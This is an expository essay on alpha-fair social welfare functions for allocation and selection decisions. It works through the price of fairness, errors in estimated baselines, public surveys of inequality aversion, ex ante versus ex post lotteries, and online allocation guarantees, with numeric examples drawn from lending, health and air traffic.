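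Cookson and colleagues study cases where a lottery chooses one option for everybody. They adapt the proportional fairness test to costs, so a lottery passes if no alternative lowers expected costs on average in proportional terms. Suppose one option imposes a cost of 1 on each of nine people, and the other imposes a cost of 1 on a tenth person only. The only lottery that passes and gives everybody some expected cost picks the first option 90% of the time. The tenth person's expected cost is then 0.1, so any increase is proportionally large and exactly offsets the proportional reductions for the other nine. The lottery is therefore more likely to choose an option the more people it harms.

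Their alternative, Flipped-MNW, measures how far each person's expected cost is below the highest cost that person could face, then maximizes the product of these numbers. In the example, this gives the option that harms nine people a probability of 10%. This again shifts the scale, with a separate constant for each person. Flipped-MNW can do worse than the first method when the burden is a set of chores to divide. It also depends on the lottery, which gives everybody some chance of escaping their worst outcome. If a decision maker chooses who bears the burden without a lottery, each of those people has a utility of zero, so the product is zero for every choice.

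Keeping whole utilities avoids the problem. Suppose two of the four candidates must each bear a burden that would lower any candidate's utility by 0.5. At alpha = 1, the welfare losses are 0.051 for A, 0.105 for B, 0.288 for C and 0.693 for D, so the rule assigns the burden to A and B, who are best able to bear it. At alpha = 0, all possible pairs tie. The formula works as long as everyone's utility stays above zero.

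Chen and colleagues write that "alpha fairness never endorses harmful choices". This is true only if the decision maker can leave places empty. In their mortgage scenario, eight in nine people would benefit from a loan, so a bank that had to lend to 95% of applicants would harm some of them whatever value of alpha it used.

### Where the numbers come from

*Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* defines a loan applicant's utility as the amount lent times the probability of repayment, which is predicted by a model trained on past borrowers. The bank can lend any amount up to the request, so nobody has to end up with zero. But at alpha = 1, the rule maximizes the sum of log utilities, and each log utility is the log of the probability plus the log of the amount. The probability therefore adds a constant and has no effect on the loans. An applicant with a 10% chance of repaying would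 get as much as one with a 90% chance, if both requested at least that much.

The paper's second model gives a utility of 0.75 to a qualified applicant who is approved, 0.25 to a qualified applicant who is refused, 0.5 to an unqualified applicant who is refused and 0 to an unqualified applicant who is approved. If the rule sums the logarithms of these utilities, approving a single unqualified applicant makes the total minus infinity. The utilities also reflect whether the bank decided correctly more than how well off people are. Unqualified applicants have a higher baseline utility, when refused, than qualified ones, though the reverse is probably true.

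In health, the usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poorer health as less. Death is a natural zero, but the decision maker must choose whether to count future years or whole lives. Suppose a 70-year-old would live 2 more years without a transplant and 8 with one, and a 30-year-old would live 10 more without and 22 with, all in good health. If the decision maker counts future years at alpha = 1, the older patient comes first, with a gain of 1.39 against 0.79. If they count whole lives, the older patient goes from 72 years to 78 and the younger from 40 to 52. The gains are then 0.08 and 0.26, so the younger patient comes first.

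Anti-poverty programmes often use household consumption as the measure of utility. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, simulate cash transfers in Ethiopia with a formula identical to the welfare gain. The baseline is a household's consumption, the benefit is the transfer, and the exponent corresponding to alpha is 3. Consumption has a clear unit and zero, but an exponent applied to it reflects both the priority given to the worse off and the greater benefit of money to the poor.

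Benefits are generally harder to estimate than baselines, because estimating a baseline requires data only on people who did not get the good, while estimating a benefit requires knowing what would have happened to the same person with and without it. Sharma and Wilder compared helping the people with the worst predicted baselines to helping those with the largest predicted benefits. Their trials covered grants to very poor families in India, job training, liquorice for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches and smaller school classes in Tennessee. With the trials' actual data, choosing by predicted benefit did clearly better only in Tennessee. With simulated accurate estimates of the benefits, it gave a higher total in all five trials. It also usually did better when they measured success by the product of utilities, which favours the worse-off.

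### Errors in the baselines of the worst-off

A higher alpha makes the selection depend less on benefits and more on baselines, and also magnifies the effect of errors in the baselines. For a small benefit a and baseline b, the welfare gain is about a × b^(−alpha), so a baseline estimate that is 1% too low makes the gain about alpha percent too high.

D's true baseline is 1. The table shows D's welfare gain if the estimate is 0.2 too low, correct, or 0.2 too high, with the benefit fixed at 0.5:

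| alpha | Estimate 0.8 | Estimate 1 (correct) | Estimate 1.2 | Average of the two wrong gains, compared with the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | Equal |
| 1 | 0.486 | 0.405 | 0.348 | 3% higher |
| 2 | 0.481 | 0.333 | 0.245 | 9% higher |
| 5 | 0.523 | 0.201 | 0.091 | 53% higher |

At alpha = 5, the gain for the low estimate is almost six times the gain for the high one. The same errors of 0.2 either way in A's baseline of 10 would change A's gain by only 18% between the lowest and highest estimates. If there were only one place and alpha were 2, the place should go to D, whose gain is 0.333 against C's 0.300, but overestimating D's baseline by 7% would give it to C.

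The last column also shows that errors don't cancel out, even if they are equally likely in both directions. Underestimating a baseline raises the estimated gain by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. At a high alpha, people whose baselines are hard to measure therefore have an advantage on average over equally badly off people whose baselines are well known. Some places meant for the worst-off will go to people who only look worst-off in the data.

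These errors can be large. Poverty programmes often use proxy means tests, which predict a household's welfare from easily observed characteristics. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on humanitarian aid, describes the evidence on the tests' accuracy as "sobering".

Better data is therefore worth more when alpha is high. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested this using a survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. They assumed a short survey costs $13 per household and a transfer is $100, and started from a typical programme that has surveyed 20% of households and can pay 5%. If the aim is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, that programme already divides its money well between surveys and transfers. With the welfare-gain formula and an exponent of 3, it would do better to survey more households and pay fewer, and a planner starting from nothing should spend much of the first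 money on surveys.

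## What fairness costs in total utility, and how to choose alpha

In a selection problem, raising alpha never increases total utility. It moves a worse-off candidate ahead of a better-off one only if the better-off candidate would gain more from being selected, so each change in who gets selected lowers the total.

In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) measure this loss as a share of the greatest possible total. If the best total is 200 and a fairer objective gives 150, the price of fairness is 25%. In their 2012 paper, Bertsimas and colleagues add a counterpart, the price of efficiency. It measures how far the lowest utility under a given alpha falls below the highest it could be, as a share of that highest value. If the lowest utility could be 10 but is 8, the price of efficiency is 20%.

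They use the lowest utility because the usual measures of inequality can favour outcomes that are worse for the worst-off. For three people, the Gini coefficient ranks utilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.72 as more equal than 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8.

The price of fairness depends on where zero is on the utility scale. In the four-candidate example, selecting C and D instead of A and B reduces total utility by 33% but reduces the benefit from the two places by 75%. The first percentage is smaller because total utility includes the candidates' baselines, which are the same whoever is selected.

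### The largest possible losses

The 2012 paper proves an upper limit on each price. Both theorems are about n players, who can be people or organisations, and have two main assumptions. First, the set of feasible utilities is convex, so any mixture of two possible lists of utilities is also possible. Second, every player has the same maximum utility, which is what they would get if the decision maker ignored everyone else.

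For any alpha above 0, the price of fairness is then at most

1 − the minimum, for x from 1 to n, of (x^(1 + 1/alpha) + n − x) / (x^(1 + 1/alpha) + (n − x)x)

At alpha = 1, the fraction simplifies to x/n + 1/x − 1/n. It is smallest when x = √n, so the upper bound on the loss is 1 − (2√n − 1)/n. As alpha goes to infinity, the bound approaches 1 − 4n/(n + 1)². With four players, the two bounds are 25% and 36%, and with 100 players they are 81% and about 96%.

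Under the same assumptions, the price of efficiency is at most

1 − the minimum, for x from r to 1, of ((n − 1)x + x^(1 − alpha)) / (n − 1 + x^(1 − alpha))

where r is the number between 0 and 1 that satisfies (1 − r)/r^alpha = n − 1. At alpha = 1, r is 1/n and the limit is 1 − (2n − 1)/n². The limits for four players are:

| alpha | Highest price of fairness | Highest price of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
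| 0.5 | 18% | 83% |
| 1 | 25% | 56% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% |
| 3 | 32% | 21% |
| No limit on alpha | 36% | 0% |

The price of fairness is highest when some people need far more of the resource than others to gain the same amount. Suppose 100 people share a budget of 10. Each unit of money adds 1 to utility for ten of them and 0.1 for the other 90, and no one's utility can exceed 1. The utilitarian division gives one unit to each of the ten, for a total utility of 10. At alpha = 1, everyone gets 0.1 units, so the ten have utilities of 0.1, the 90 have 0.01, and the total is 1.9. The loss is 81%, which equals the limit for 100 people at alpha = 1.

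*The Price of Fairness* presents this case as a network with ten links, where ten connections use one link each and 90 connections use all ten. Mo and Walrand's network is a smaller one of the same kind, with two links and three connections. Max-min fairness lowers the smaller network's total rate from 2 to 1.5, and this 25% loss is the largest possible for three players.

The price of efficiency is highest when only one person is expensive to help. Suppose four people share one unit of money. Three of them need a quarter of it to reach their maximum utility of 1, and the fourth needs all of it. Proportional fairness (alpha = 1) gives everyone a quarter, so the fourth person's utility is 0.25. Equalizing utilities would give everyone 0.57, so the fourth person's utility is 56% lower than it could be. The utilitarian division is also a quarter each, so proportional fairness gives the worst-off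 person nothing extra here.

The limits are looser when the players' maximum utilities differ. For example, with four players and a largest maximum 1.6 times the smallest, the limit on the price of fairness at alpha = 1 rises from 25% to 37%.

### Why the limits do not cover selections

A transplant can't be divided, so the feasible utilities in a selection are separate points, not a convex set. *The Price of Fairness* shows how much this matters with a two-person example. Either one person gets everything, for utilities of 1 and 0, or they split the resource in a way that wastes most of it, for utilities of, say, 0.01 each. The split is optimal under both proportional fairness (alpha = 1) and max-min fairness, but its total utility is 98% lower. If the set were convex and both people had the same maximum utility, the loss would be at most 8.6% under proportional fairness and 11.1% under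 max-min fairness.

Assuming equal maximum utilities doesn't work either. A candidate's maximum utility is a + b, the utility with a place. If this were the same for everyone, the candidates with the largest benefits would also have the lowest baselines, so every alpha would select the same people and fairness would not reduce total utility. Alpha can therefore affect who is selected only when the maximum utilities differ. Dividing each person's utility by their own maximum doesn't help, because it makes the maximums equal, and the rule then selects the same people at every alpha.

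When candidates' maximum utilities differ, the loss can be close to 100% even with two candidates and one place. Suppose a place would raise P's utility from 1 to 100 and Q's from 0.01 to 1.01. At alpha = 1, Q gets the place, because it would multiply Q's utility by 101 and P's by only 100. Total utility is then 2.01 instead of 100.01, a loss of 98%.

Randomising changes this if the decision maker applies the objective to expected utilities. A lottery between two selections gives a mixture of their expected utilities, so the set of achievable expected utilities becomes convex and the theorems apply. In the example, the best lottery at alpha = 1 gives P and Q almost equal chances. Their expected utilities are 50.5 and 0.51, and the expected loss is 49%, within the limit of just under 50% set by the version of the theorem for unequal maximum utilities. The theorem bounds only the expected loss,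 and the loss after the draw is either zero or 98%.

The worst case may also be far from typical. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (Glazner and Leshem, 2026) studies the division of many different indivisible goods when each person's utility for each good is an independent random draw from the same distribution. It proves that if the number of goods is a fixed multiple of the number of people and very high utilities are rare enough, the fraction of total utility lost to max-min fairness shrinks to zero as both numbers grow. For example, with 1,000 people, 1,000 goods and utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worst-off person gets about 0.993, so the loss is less than 1%. The loss is small because people want different things, so almost everyone can get something they value highly. That reason doesn't apply to a selection, where everybody wants the same good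 and some people get nothing.

Anyone making a selection therefore has to calculate the loss for the candidates at hand or for similar ones. The loss is sometimes small. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) models people turned down by an algorithm who compete for limited help in getting a better decision. Moving from the utilitarian setting to the one most focused on equity lowered total welfare by 3.4%.

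### Four airlines in bad weather

The 2012 paper tests its approach on air traffic. When bad weather reduces capacity, the US Federal Aviation Administration has to reassign take-off and landing slots. At the time, it rationed them according to the original schedule. Researchers had proposed schedules that would cut total delay by close to 10%, but the agency had not adopted any of them, partly because it was unclear whether the airlines would share the gains fairly.

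Bertsimas and colleagues modelled four airlines with about 4,000 flights at 54 airports, using data from two days with severe weather. An airline's utility was the number of minutes of delay that it saved compared with the existing practice, with a minute of delay in the air counting as 1.5 minutes on the ground. The results were:

| alpha | Total minutes saved, 13 May 2005 | Least-helped airline | Total minutes saved, 27 July 2006 | Least-helped airline |
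|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,230 | 0 | 3,337.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4,020 | 802.5 | 3,172.5 | 675 |
| 1 | 3,952.5 | 892.5 | 3,165 | 735 |
| 2 | 3,907.5 | 930 | 3,150 | 757.5 |
| No limit | 3,870 | 967.5 | 3,150 | 787.5 |

Under the utilitarian schedule, one airline saved nothing in May and two saved nothing in July. An alpha of 0.5 was enough to give every airline a substantial saving, and it reduced the total by only 5% on each day. Even max-min fairness reduced the total by just 8.5% in May and 5.6% in July, far below the limit of 36%.

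Fairness reduced total utility much more when the researchers counted delay to passengers instead of delay to flights. Two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the others, so a minute saved on their flights added more to total utility. At alpha = 1, the loss on the May day rose from 6.6% to 23%, and under max-min fairness it rose from 8.5% to 31%. The weather and the flights were the same, so the difference comes entirely from how the researchers measured utility.

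These results provide little evidence about selections. Delay can be divided into small amounts, so every airline could save something and the study did not need to count baselines. The study also covers fairness between four airlines, and an airline's savings could still be spread very unevenly among its passengers.

### Setting alpha by what it costs

One way to choose alpha is to decide how much total utility can acceptably be lost. Suppose a manager allocating among four players wants to be as fair as possible without losing more than 20%. The 2012 paper gives an alpha of about 1, based on its graph, but the limit on the loss from its own formula is 25% at that value, and its air traffic section uses an alpha of about 0.5 for the same target. Solving the formula gives about 0.6. A manager who instead wants to maximize total utility while keeping the lowest utility within 20% of its highest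 possible value would need an alpha of about 3.

Another way to choose alpha is to balance the two prices. For four players, their limits are nearly equal at alpha = 2 (30% and 32%). For 100 players, the limits are equal at an alpha of about 1.7, but at about 88%, so balancing them guarantees very little.

The paper suggests that with four players, a manager should consider only alpha values between about 0.5 and 2, or choose one of the extremes. It argues that above 2 the upper bound on the price of fairness hardly rises, and that below 0.5 giving up a little fairness greatly increases efficiency. But in the air traffic study, going from 0.5 to 0 raised the total by only about 5% and left at least one airline with nothing. The advice about high values is also risky for selections, where replacing alpha = 2 with leximin can give a place to someone who would barely benefit.

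A manager could also calculate the losses for past cases and use them to choose alpha. Bertsimas and colleagues object that airlines would argue about which days to include, and that past days may not resemble future ones. The worst-case limits avoid both problems but can be too cautious. A manager using them to keep the loss below 20% would have chosen an alpha of about 0.5, although full max-min fairness met that target on both days when utility was measured by flight delay.

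*A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) reports that the right alpha for a particular trade-off is often not apparent in advance, and that decision makers usually solve the problem for several values and check whether any result is satisfactory. In a selection problem, the decision maker can list every selection that any alpha would produce, because each pair of candidates changes order at most once as alpha rises. With 100 candidates, the ranking changes at most 4,950 times, and many of these changes don't affect who gets a place.

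Someone who can see which candidates win at each alpha can choose the value that favours a particular person. It's safer to list the winners at each alpha using past or invented candidates, and to fix alpha before the real ones apply.

Alpha can also be estimated from past decisions. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) estimates which power mean best matches a policymaker's judgments, using either ratings of outcomes or comparisons between pairs of outcomes. For example, if an official follows an alpha-fair rule and prefers selecting B and C over either A and B or C and D, her alpha must be between 0.69 and 1.37. The paper proves that the number of examples needed grows only polynomially, even when the judgments are noisy. Because the method recovers the values behind past decisions, an alpha estimated from unfair decisions will carry the unfairness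 forward.

Each of these methods produces a single alpha, which may not suit every situation. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* gives a rule that adjusts to the situation. In its simplest version, the score of an outcome is a weighted average of the mean and the lowest utility, and the weight on the lowest utility equals the score itself. Solving for the score gives mean / (1 + mean − lowest).

Suppose one ventilator could go to either of two patients, whose chances of survival without it are 30% and 50%, and it would multiply either chance by 1.8. Giving it to the weaker patient scores 0.51, against 0.46 for the stronger one. If both starting chances were halved, the scores would be 0.257 and 0.261, so the stronger patient would get it. An alpha-fair rule would choose the same patient in both situations, the weaker one if alpha is above 1 and the stronger one if alpha is below 1.

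### Asking the public

If alpha is a value judgment, a public body might want to base it on the public's views. Most surveys of those views have been about health. In *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026) told people to assume that the poorest fifth of Americans can expect 58 years of healthy life and the richest fifth 72. Respondents then answered seven questions, each a choice between two programmes. Programme A always added 3 years for the poorest and 7 for the richest. Programme B always added 3 years for the richest, while its gain for the poorest fell by one year per question, from 8 to 2.

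The point where a person switches from B to A shows how averse they are to inequality. Someone who chooses B when it gives the poorest 4 extra years, but A when B gives them only 3, is treated as indifferent at 3.5. The poorest and richest would then have 61.5 and 75 years under B, and 61 and 79 under A. The two options are equally good at an alpha of about 9.1, which was also the median alpha.

Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, found a median of 10.95 among 244 people in England. In both countries, the median answer implies that a gain to the poorest fifth is six to seven times as important as the same gain to the richest fifth. But results vary a lot between studies. The systematic review *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health* found 15 British studies, of which eight found evidence of aversion,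 two found none and five were mixed. The highest estimate of alpha was 28.9.

The American respondents also disagreed sharply, which the median doesn't show. Of the 965 people in the sample, only 440 gave consistent answers. Of those, 132 always chose programme A and 154 always chose B. Some may have held these views, but a person who clicked the same button without reading would give the same answers.

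No alpha of 0 or more can represent most of the answers. About a third of the 440 respondents favoured the richest, which implies a negative alpha. Another 41% preferred B even when it gave the poorest no more than A did and gave the richest 4 years less, which violates the condition that more utility is better. Using the median as society's alpha would therefore adopt a view that few respondents held.

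### Why a value for income or health cannot be reused

Even if a survey produced a clear answer, the number would apply only to the scale the survey used. An alpha of 9.1 is moderate for years of healthy life, because the richest fifth have only 1.24 times as many as the poorest, so a small gain to the poorest counts about 7 times as much (1.24 to the power 9.1). On a scale where one candidate has a utility of 5 and another has 10, the same alpha would make a small gain to the first count about 550 times as much. The British survey on life satisfaction gave an alpha of 0.48, but these two numbers alone don't show that people care far more about inequality in health than in happiness.

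Survey respondents may also react to more than the health of the groups described. In the British review, studies that compared rich and poor groups produced estimates such as 10.95 and 28.9, while one that gave no information about wealth produced 5.8 to 7.6. Respondents may have wanted to help the poor partly because they are poor, or because they think the health gap is unjust. If so, the estimates from the rich-poor comparisons are too high for choosing between patients whose wealth the hospital doesn't consider.

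Inequality aversion measured over income reflects both alpha and the greater value of a dollar to the poor. Suppose utility is income to the power 1 − e, with e between 0 and 1. An alpha applied to utility is then equivalent to an aversion of e + (1 − e) × alpha applied to income. If a survey finds an aversion of 0.75 over income, e could be 0.75 and alpha 0, or both could be 0.5. Distinguishing these cases requires separate evidence on how utility rises with income.

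Official distributional weights are usually meant to adjust only for the effect of income on utility. A 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the main US guidance on regulatory cost-benefit analysis, added the option of weights based on the marginal utility of income, as *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), which argues for such weights, explains that they make each recorded dollar represent the same amount of utility, whoever receives it. The Trump administration rescinded the revision in 2025.

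In the UK, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes that the marginal utility of consumption has an elasticity of 1.0, and cites other estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. With an elasticity of 1, an extra pound is worth twice as much to somebody with half the consumption. With 1.5, it is worth 2.8 times as much. These elasticities convert money into utility, and after the conversion a one-unit gain in utility counts equally for everyone, so they are compatible with alpha = 0. If a decision maker set alpha to 1.0 for utilities that already allow for the greater value of money to the poor, they would be giving extra priority to the worse off that the official elasticity doesn't support.

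The Treasury does not apply the income figure to health. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) sets a discount rate of 1.5% a year for future health benefits, compared with an initial 3.5% for most other benefits. Part of the usual rate reflects the assumption that people will be richer in future and get less utility from extra money, but an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise.

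A decision maker can reuse the judgment behind an alpha, rather than the alpha itself. Suppose a hospital accepts that a small gain to the poorest fifth should count seven times as much as the same gain to the richest fifth. If it puts the typical members of these groups at 5 and 10 on its own utility scale, the matching alpha is log 7 / log 2, or about 2.8. If it puts them at 5 and 6, the matching alpha is about 10.7. The hospital still has to decide whether the sevenfold weight reflects how well off the groups are or something else, such as the injustice of the gap between them.

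## Lotteries and candidates who arrive one at a time

A lottery can give every candidate a chance of a place even if only one will get it. The value of that chance under an alpha-fair objective depends on when the expectation is taken. An ex ante objective calculates each person's expected utility and then applies the alpha-fair formula. An ex post objective applies the formula to each possible outcome and then takes the probability-weighted average.

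A lottery can be scored by applying W to each person's average utility or by averaging W over the possible outcomes. At alpha = 0 the two scores are equal, because W is a sum and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For any alpha above 0, each person's term in W rises more slowly as utility increases, so the term for an average utility is larger than the average of the terms, and the two scores can rank lotteries differently.

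### Two identical patients and one organ

Suppose Ann and Bob both need an organ, and each would have a utility of 4 with it and 1 without it. A hospital can give the organ to Ann or toss a coin. To bring out a further difference, suppose it could also join a programme with a 50% chance of providing organs for both patients and a 50% chance of providing none. At alpha = 1, the options score as follows, where M is the average form of the objective:

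| Option | Ex ante: M of the expected utilities | Ex post: average of M | Ex post: average of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the organ to Ann | 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| Toss a coin for it | 2.5 | 2 | 1.39 |
| Organs for both or for neither | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.39 |

The ex ante objective ranks the toss above choosing Ann at every alpha above 0. The ex post objective ranks them equally, because one patient ends up with 4 and the other with 1 either way.

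The last two columns differ because W is a sum with one term per person. Its average depends only on each person's own chances, not on whether Ann and Bob are lucky together or at each other's expense. For the same individual chances, the average of M is higher when the two are more often equally well off.

No lottery can beat the best single selection ex post, since an average is never higher than the highest number in it. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, prove that when an AI model has to guess a user's unstated preferences under an ex post objective, one fixed response does at least as well as a random choice among responses. They also find that when alpha is above 0, the best response may be a compromise that partly suits each type of user. This kind of compromise isn't possible when a single organ has to go to one patient.

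The order of the steps matters even without a lottery, because the result of a selection is often uncertain. The usual rule for selections is ex ante about this uncertainty, since the selection benefit a is an expected value. The earlier mortgage has a 90% chance of adding 6 to the borrower's utility and a 10% chance of subtracting 10, so its expected benefit is 4.4. If her baseline is 12 and alpha = 2, her welfare gain from that expected benefit is 0.022. An ex post lender would instead calculate the welfare gain for each outcome and then average, which gives −0.017. That lender would turn her down, although the loan helps her on average.

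### Is the toss really better?

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities, Diamond (1967) took the ex ante side. Harsanyi's assumptions imply that two options are equally good if their results are equally good however chance turns out. If it is as good for Ann to get the organ as for Bob, then a coin toss between them has an equally good result either way, so it can't be better than giving the organ to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was clearly better, because it gives Bob a fair chance and choosing Ann gives him none.

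One reply is to include the unfairness in the utilities. If Bob is worse off for never having had a chance, his utility after being passed over might be 0.9 instead of 1, and the ex post objective favours the toss too. The philosopher John Broome proposed something similar. But the hospital would have to measure that harm, and it is hard to see how it could.

A more serious problem for the ex ante view is how much inequality it accepts. Suppose a toss leaves one person with a utility of 100 and the other with 0.01, and the alternative is 50 each for certain. Each person's expected utility from the toss is 50.005, so the ex ante objective ranks the toss higher at every alpha, including the maximin limit. An objective meant to protect the worst-off therefore selects a toss that is certain to leave someone with almost nothing. Ex post, M at alpha = 1 is 1 with the toss and 50 without it.

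The legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico defend the ex post view in *Inequality and Uncertainty*. According to *Welfare-Based Ex Post Egalitarianism* (2007), they hold that egalitarians should care about the expected equality of people's actual well-being, not only the equality of their prospects. The view still conflicts with Harsanyi's assumptions, since the ex post objective rules out this toss even though both people would choose it.

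Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, also defends averaging M, and answers Diamond directly. He starts from the option of giving the prize to Ann and changes it one step at a time:

- A device selects the winner, and the name is printed on it. If the name is Ann's, nothing has changed. If it is Bob's, an impartial judge should think the result just as good.
- The same device has a name that nobody can read. The judge would have reached the same verdict whichever name was on it, so not being able to read it shouldn't matter.
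- A coin takes the place of the device. Given how somebody will toss it, the coin will also pick one particular winner, whose name nobody knows yet.

Each step looks harmless, but together they lead from choosing Ann to tossing a coin. Fleurbaey suggests people resist the conclusion because they suspect Ann got the prize through favouritism. If an earlier toss had picked her, most of the objection would disappear.

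The ex ante objective also has a problem after the toss. Suppose the coin lands in Ann's favour. Giving her the organ now scores 2 and another toss scores 2.5, so a hospital that recalculated after each toss would keep tossing. The economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal proposed letting the decision depend on the past, so that Bob's earlier chance still counts. In practice this means applying the objective once, before the toss, and sticking to the result.

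People seem to judge fairness differently once they know a lottery's result. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) tested this in a laboratory in *When Fair Isn't Fair*. According to *When Fairness Isn't Fair*, a presentation of the experiment, subjects most often chose the option that was fair ex ante while the result was unknown, then switched to the option that was fair ex post. The researchers checked whether subjects wanted to commit themselves in advance and what they planned to do in each case. The answers supported the explanation that subjects were consistent but cared about more than consequences.

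Anyone who finds both views partly right can combine them. Fleurbaey reports a proposal by Elchanan Ben-Porath and colleagues to take a weighted sum of an ex ante and an ex post criterion. With equal weights on the first two columns of the table, choosing Ann scores 2, the toss 2.25, and organs for both or neither 2.5. Fleurbaey describes this order as intuitive.

The ex ante and ex post views also differ over rescues. Suppose ten people have a 50% chance of surviving and 990 others have a 99% chance. A rescue would raise the ten to 60%, saving one life on average. A prevention programme would give each of the 990 a smaller improvement and save 1.5 lives on average. If utility is the chance of survival, the ex ante welfare gain at alpha = 1 is larger for the rescue (1.82) than for prevention (1.51). Fleurbaey notes that an ex post approach would minimize deaths and so favour prevention. He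 thinks this difference helps explain why people spend so much more on saving identified victims than on preventing future deaths.

### Lotteries between unequal candidates

When two candidates have equal welfare gains, a coin toss is optimal on both views, so a decision maker might as well use one. The choice of objective matters when the gains differ.

Candidates B and C from the earlier example have baselines of 5 and 2 and benefits of 6 and 3. If there is one place and no lottery, B gets it when alpha is below about 0.82, and C gets it otherwise. At alpha = 1, the best ex ante lottery gives C a 58% chance and B a 42% chance. Their expected utilities are then 3.75 and 7.5, and M is 5.30, compared with 5 if C gets the place for certain. Under the ex post objective, C gets the place outright.

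Under the ex ante objective, a lottery is optimal at every finite alpha above about 0.41, and C's chance rises towards 100% as alpha grows. Ranking candidates by welfare gain doesn't produce this lottery, because the ranking only considers giving a candidate a whole place or none. The first 10 percentage points of a candidate's chance add more to the ex ante objective than the last 10.

### Deciding before seeing everyone

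The welfare-gain ranking requires the whole list of candidates. Sometimes the decision maker has to decide on each candidate before seeing the next, for example when a relief agency handles requests as they come in. Dütting and colleagues study how well a decision maker can do in this situation.

In their model, n claimants arrive in a fixed order. Each has a value per unit of the good, drawn independently from that claimant's own probability distribution. The planner has one unit to give out, sees each claimant's value on arrival, and must immediately decide what share to give them. A claimant's utility is the share times the value. The planner is compared with a "prophet" who sees every value before giving out anything. For alpha = 0, Krengel and Sucheston proved in 1977 that a planner who knows the distributions can always achieve an expected total of at least half the prophet's, and that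 no higher fraction can be guaranteed.

The simplest example has no uncertainty. The first claimant's value is 1 and the second's is 2. The utilitarian planner gives everything to the second. In the maximin limit, the first gets 2/3 of the good and the second gets 1/3, so both have a utility of 2/3. For alpha between these extremes, the formula that Dütting and colleagues derive for the best division gives shares in proportion to value^((1 − alpha)/alpha):

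| alpha | First claimant's share | Second claimant's share | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 and 1.333 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.586 | 0.414 | 0.586 and 0.828 |
| No limit | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 and 0.667 |

The claimant with the higher value gets the larger share when alpha is below 1 and the smaller share when alpha is above 1. At alpha = 1, the shares are equal whatever the values are, so a planner who splits the good equally does as well as the prophet in every case, without knowing anything about the values.

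### Guarantees when the planner judges by expected utilities

Ex ante, the guarantee of one half holds at every alpha if the planner knows the distributions. The proof builds on the result for alpha = 0, which also holds if the claimants have different weights in the total. The planner can mix policies by lottery, so the achievable lists of expected utilities form a convex set. If half of some list that the prophet can achieve were outside this set, there would be weights for which the planner got less than half of the prophet's weighted total, contradicting the alpha = 0 result. So the planner can give every claimant at least half of what the prophet would give them on average. This gives the guarantee at every alpha because halving all the utilities halves M.

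A case with two claimants shows why the planner can't do better. The first always has a value of 1. The second has a value of 100 with a 1% chance and 0 otherwise. The prophet gives the good to the first claimant unless the second has the high value, so each has an expected utility of about 0.99. The planner must set the first claimant's share before learning the second's value, and any increase in the first's expected utility lowers the second's by the same amount. The best equal outcome is therefore an expected utility of 0.5 each.

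Often the planner doesn't know the distributions and has only past samples from them. With n claimants and alpha above 0 and up to 1, a number of samples per claimant proportional to n log n is enough for a guarantee that doesn't shrink as n grows. But the guaranteed fraction is only about 0.18%. An equal split always guarantees 1/n, which is better for up to 550 claimants, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest for now.

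Above alpha = 1, no finite number of samples guarantees more than 1/n. Suppose one of ten claimants always has a value of 1, while the other nine usually have a value of 1 but very rarely an enormous one. Past samples will almost certainly all be 1, so the planner can't tell who the steady claimant is. The prophet gives that person nearly everything, and the other nine still have very high expected utilities because of their rare enormous values.

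Suppose the planner gives out half of the good in ten equal shares and saves the other half for an enormous value. The steady claimant gets a twentieth of what the prophet would give them, and the others get about half or more. At alpha = 1, M is still about 40% of the prophet's, because the steady claimant's loss affects only one of the ten factors in a product. At any alpha above 1, if the enormous values are rare and large enough, M depends almost entirely on the steady claimant and falls to about 5% of the prophet's. Giving the steady claimant a larger share would help, but the planner doesn't know who that is.

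Here every sample is accurate, but the planner lacks information about events too rare to appear in the data. This problem differs from the errors in estimated baselines that a high alpha magnifies.

### Guarantees when every outcome counts

Ex post, the planner has to achieve a good division in each run, because a claimant's bad luck in one run isn't offset by good luck in another. Dütting and colleagues prove that if alpha is above 0 and below 1 and the planner knows the distributions, the planner can get at least 19% of the prophet's average M. They conjecture that the best possible guarantee is 50%, and have proved this for alpha = 0.5. If the planner instead has only one past sample per claimant, the guarantee is about 8% at alpha = 0.5 but only about 0.001% at 0.9.

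For any alpha above 1, the best possible guarantee is exactly 1/n, even if the planner knows the distributions. For example, in the maximin limit with two claimants, suppose the first has a value of 1 and the second has a value of 0.01 with a 99% chance and a million with a 1% chance. To raise the lower utility, the prophet gives almost everything to the second claimant when that claimant's value is 0.01, and almost everything to the first when it is a million. The prophet's lower utility averages 0.0198. The planner must commit to a share for the first claimant before seeing the second claimant's value, and can reach an average of only about 0.01.

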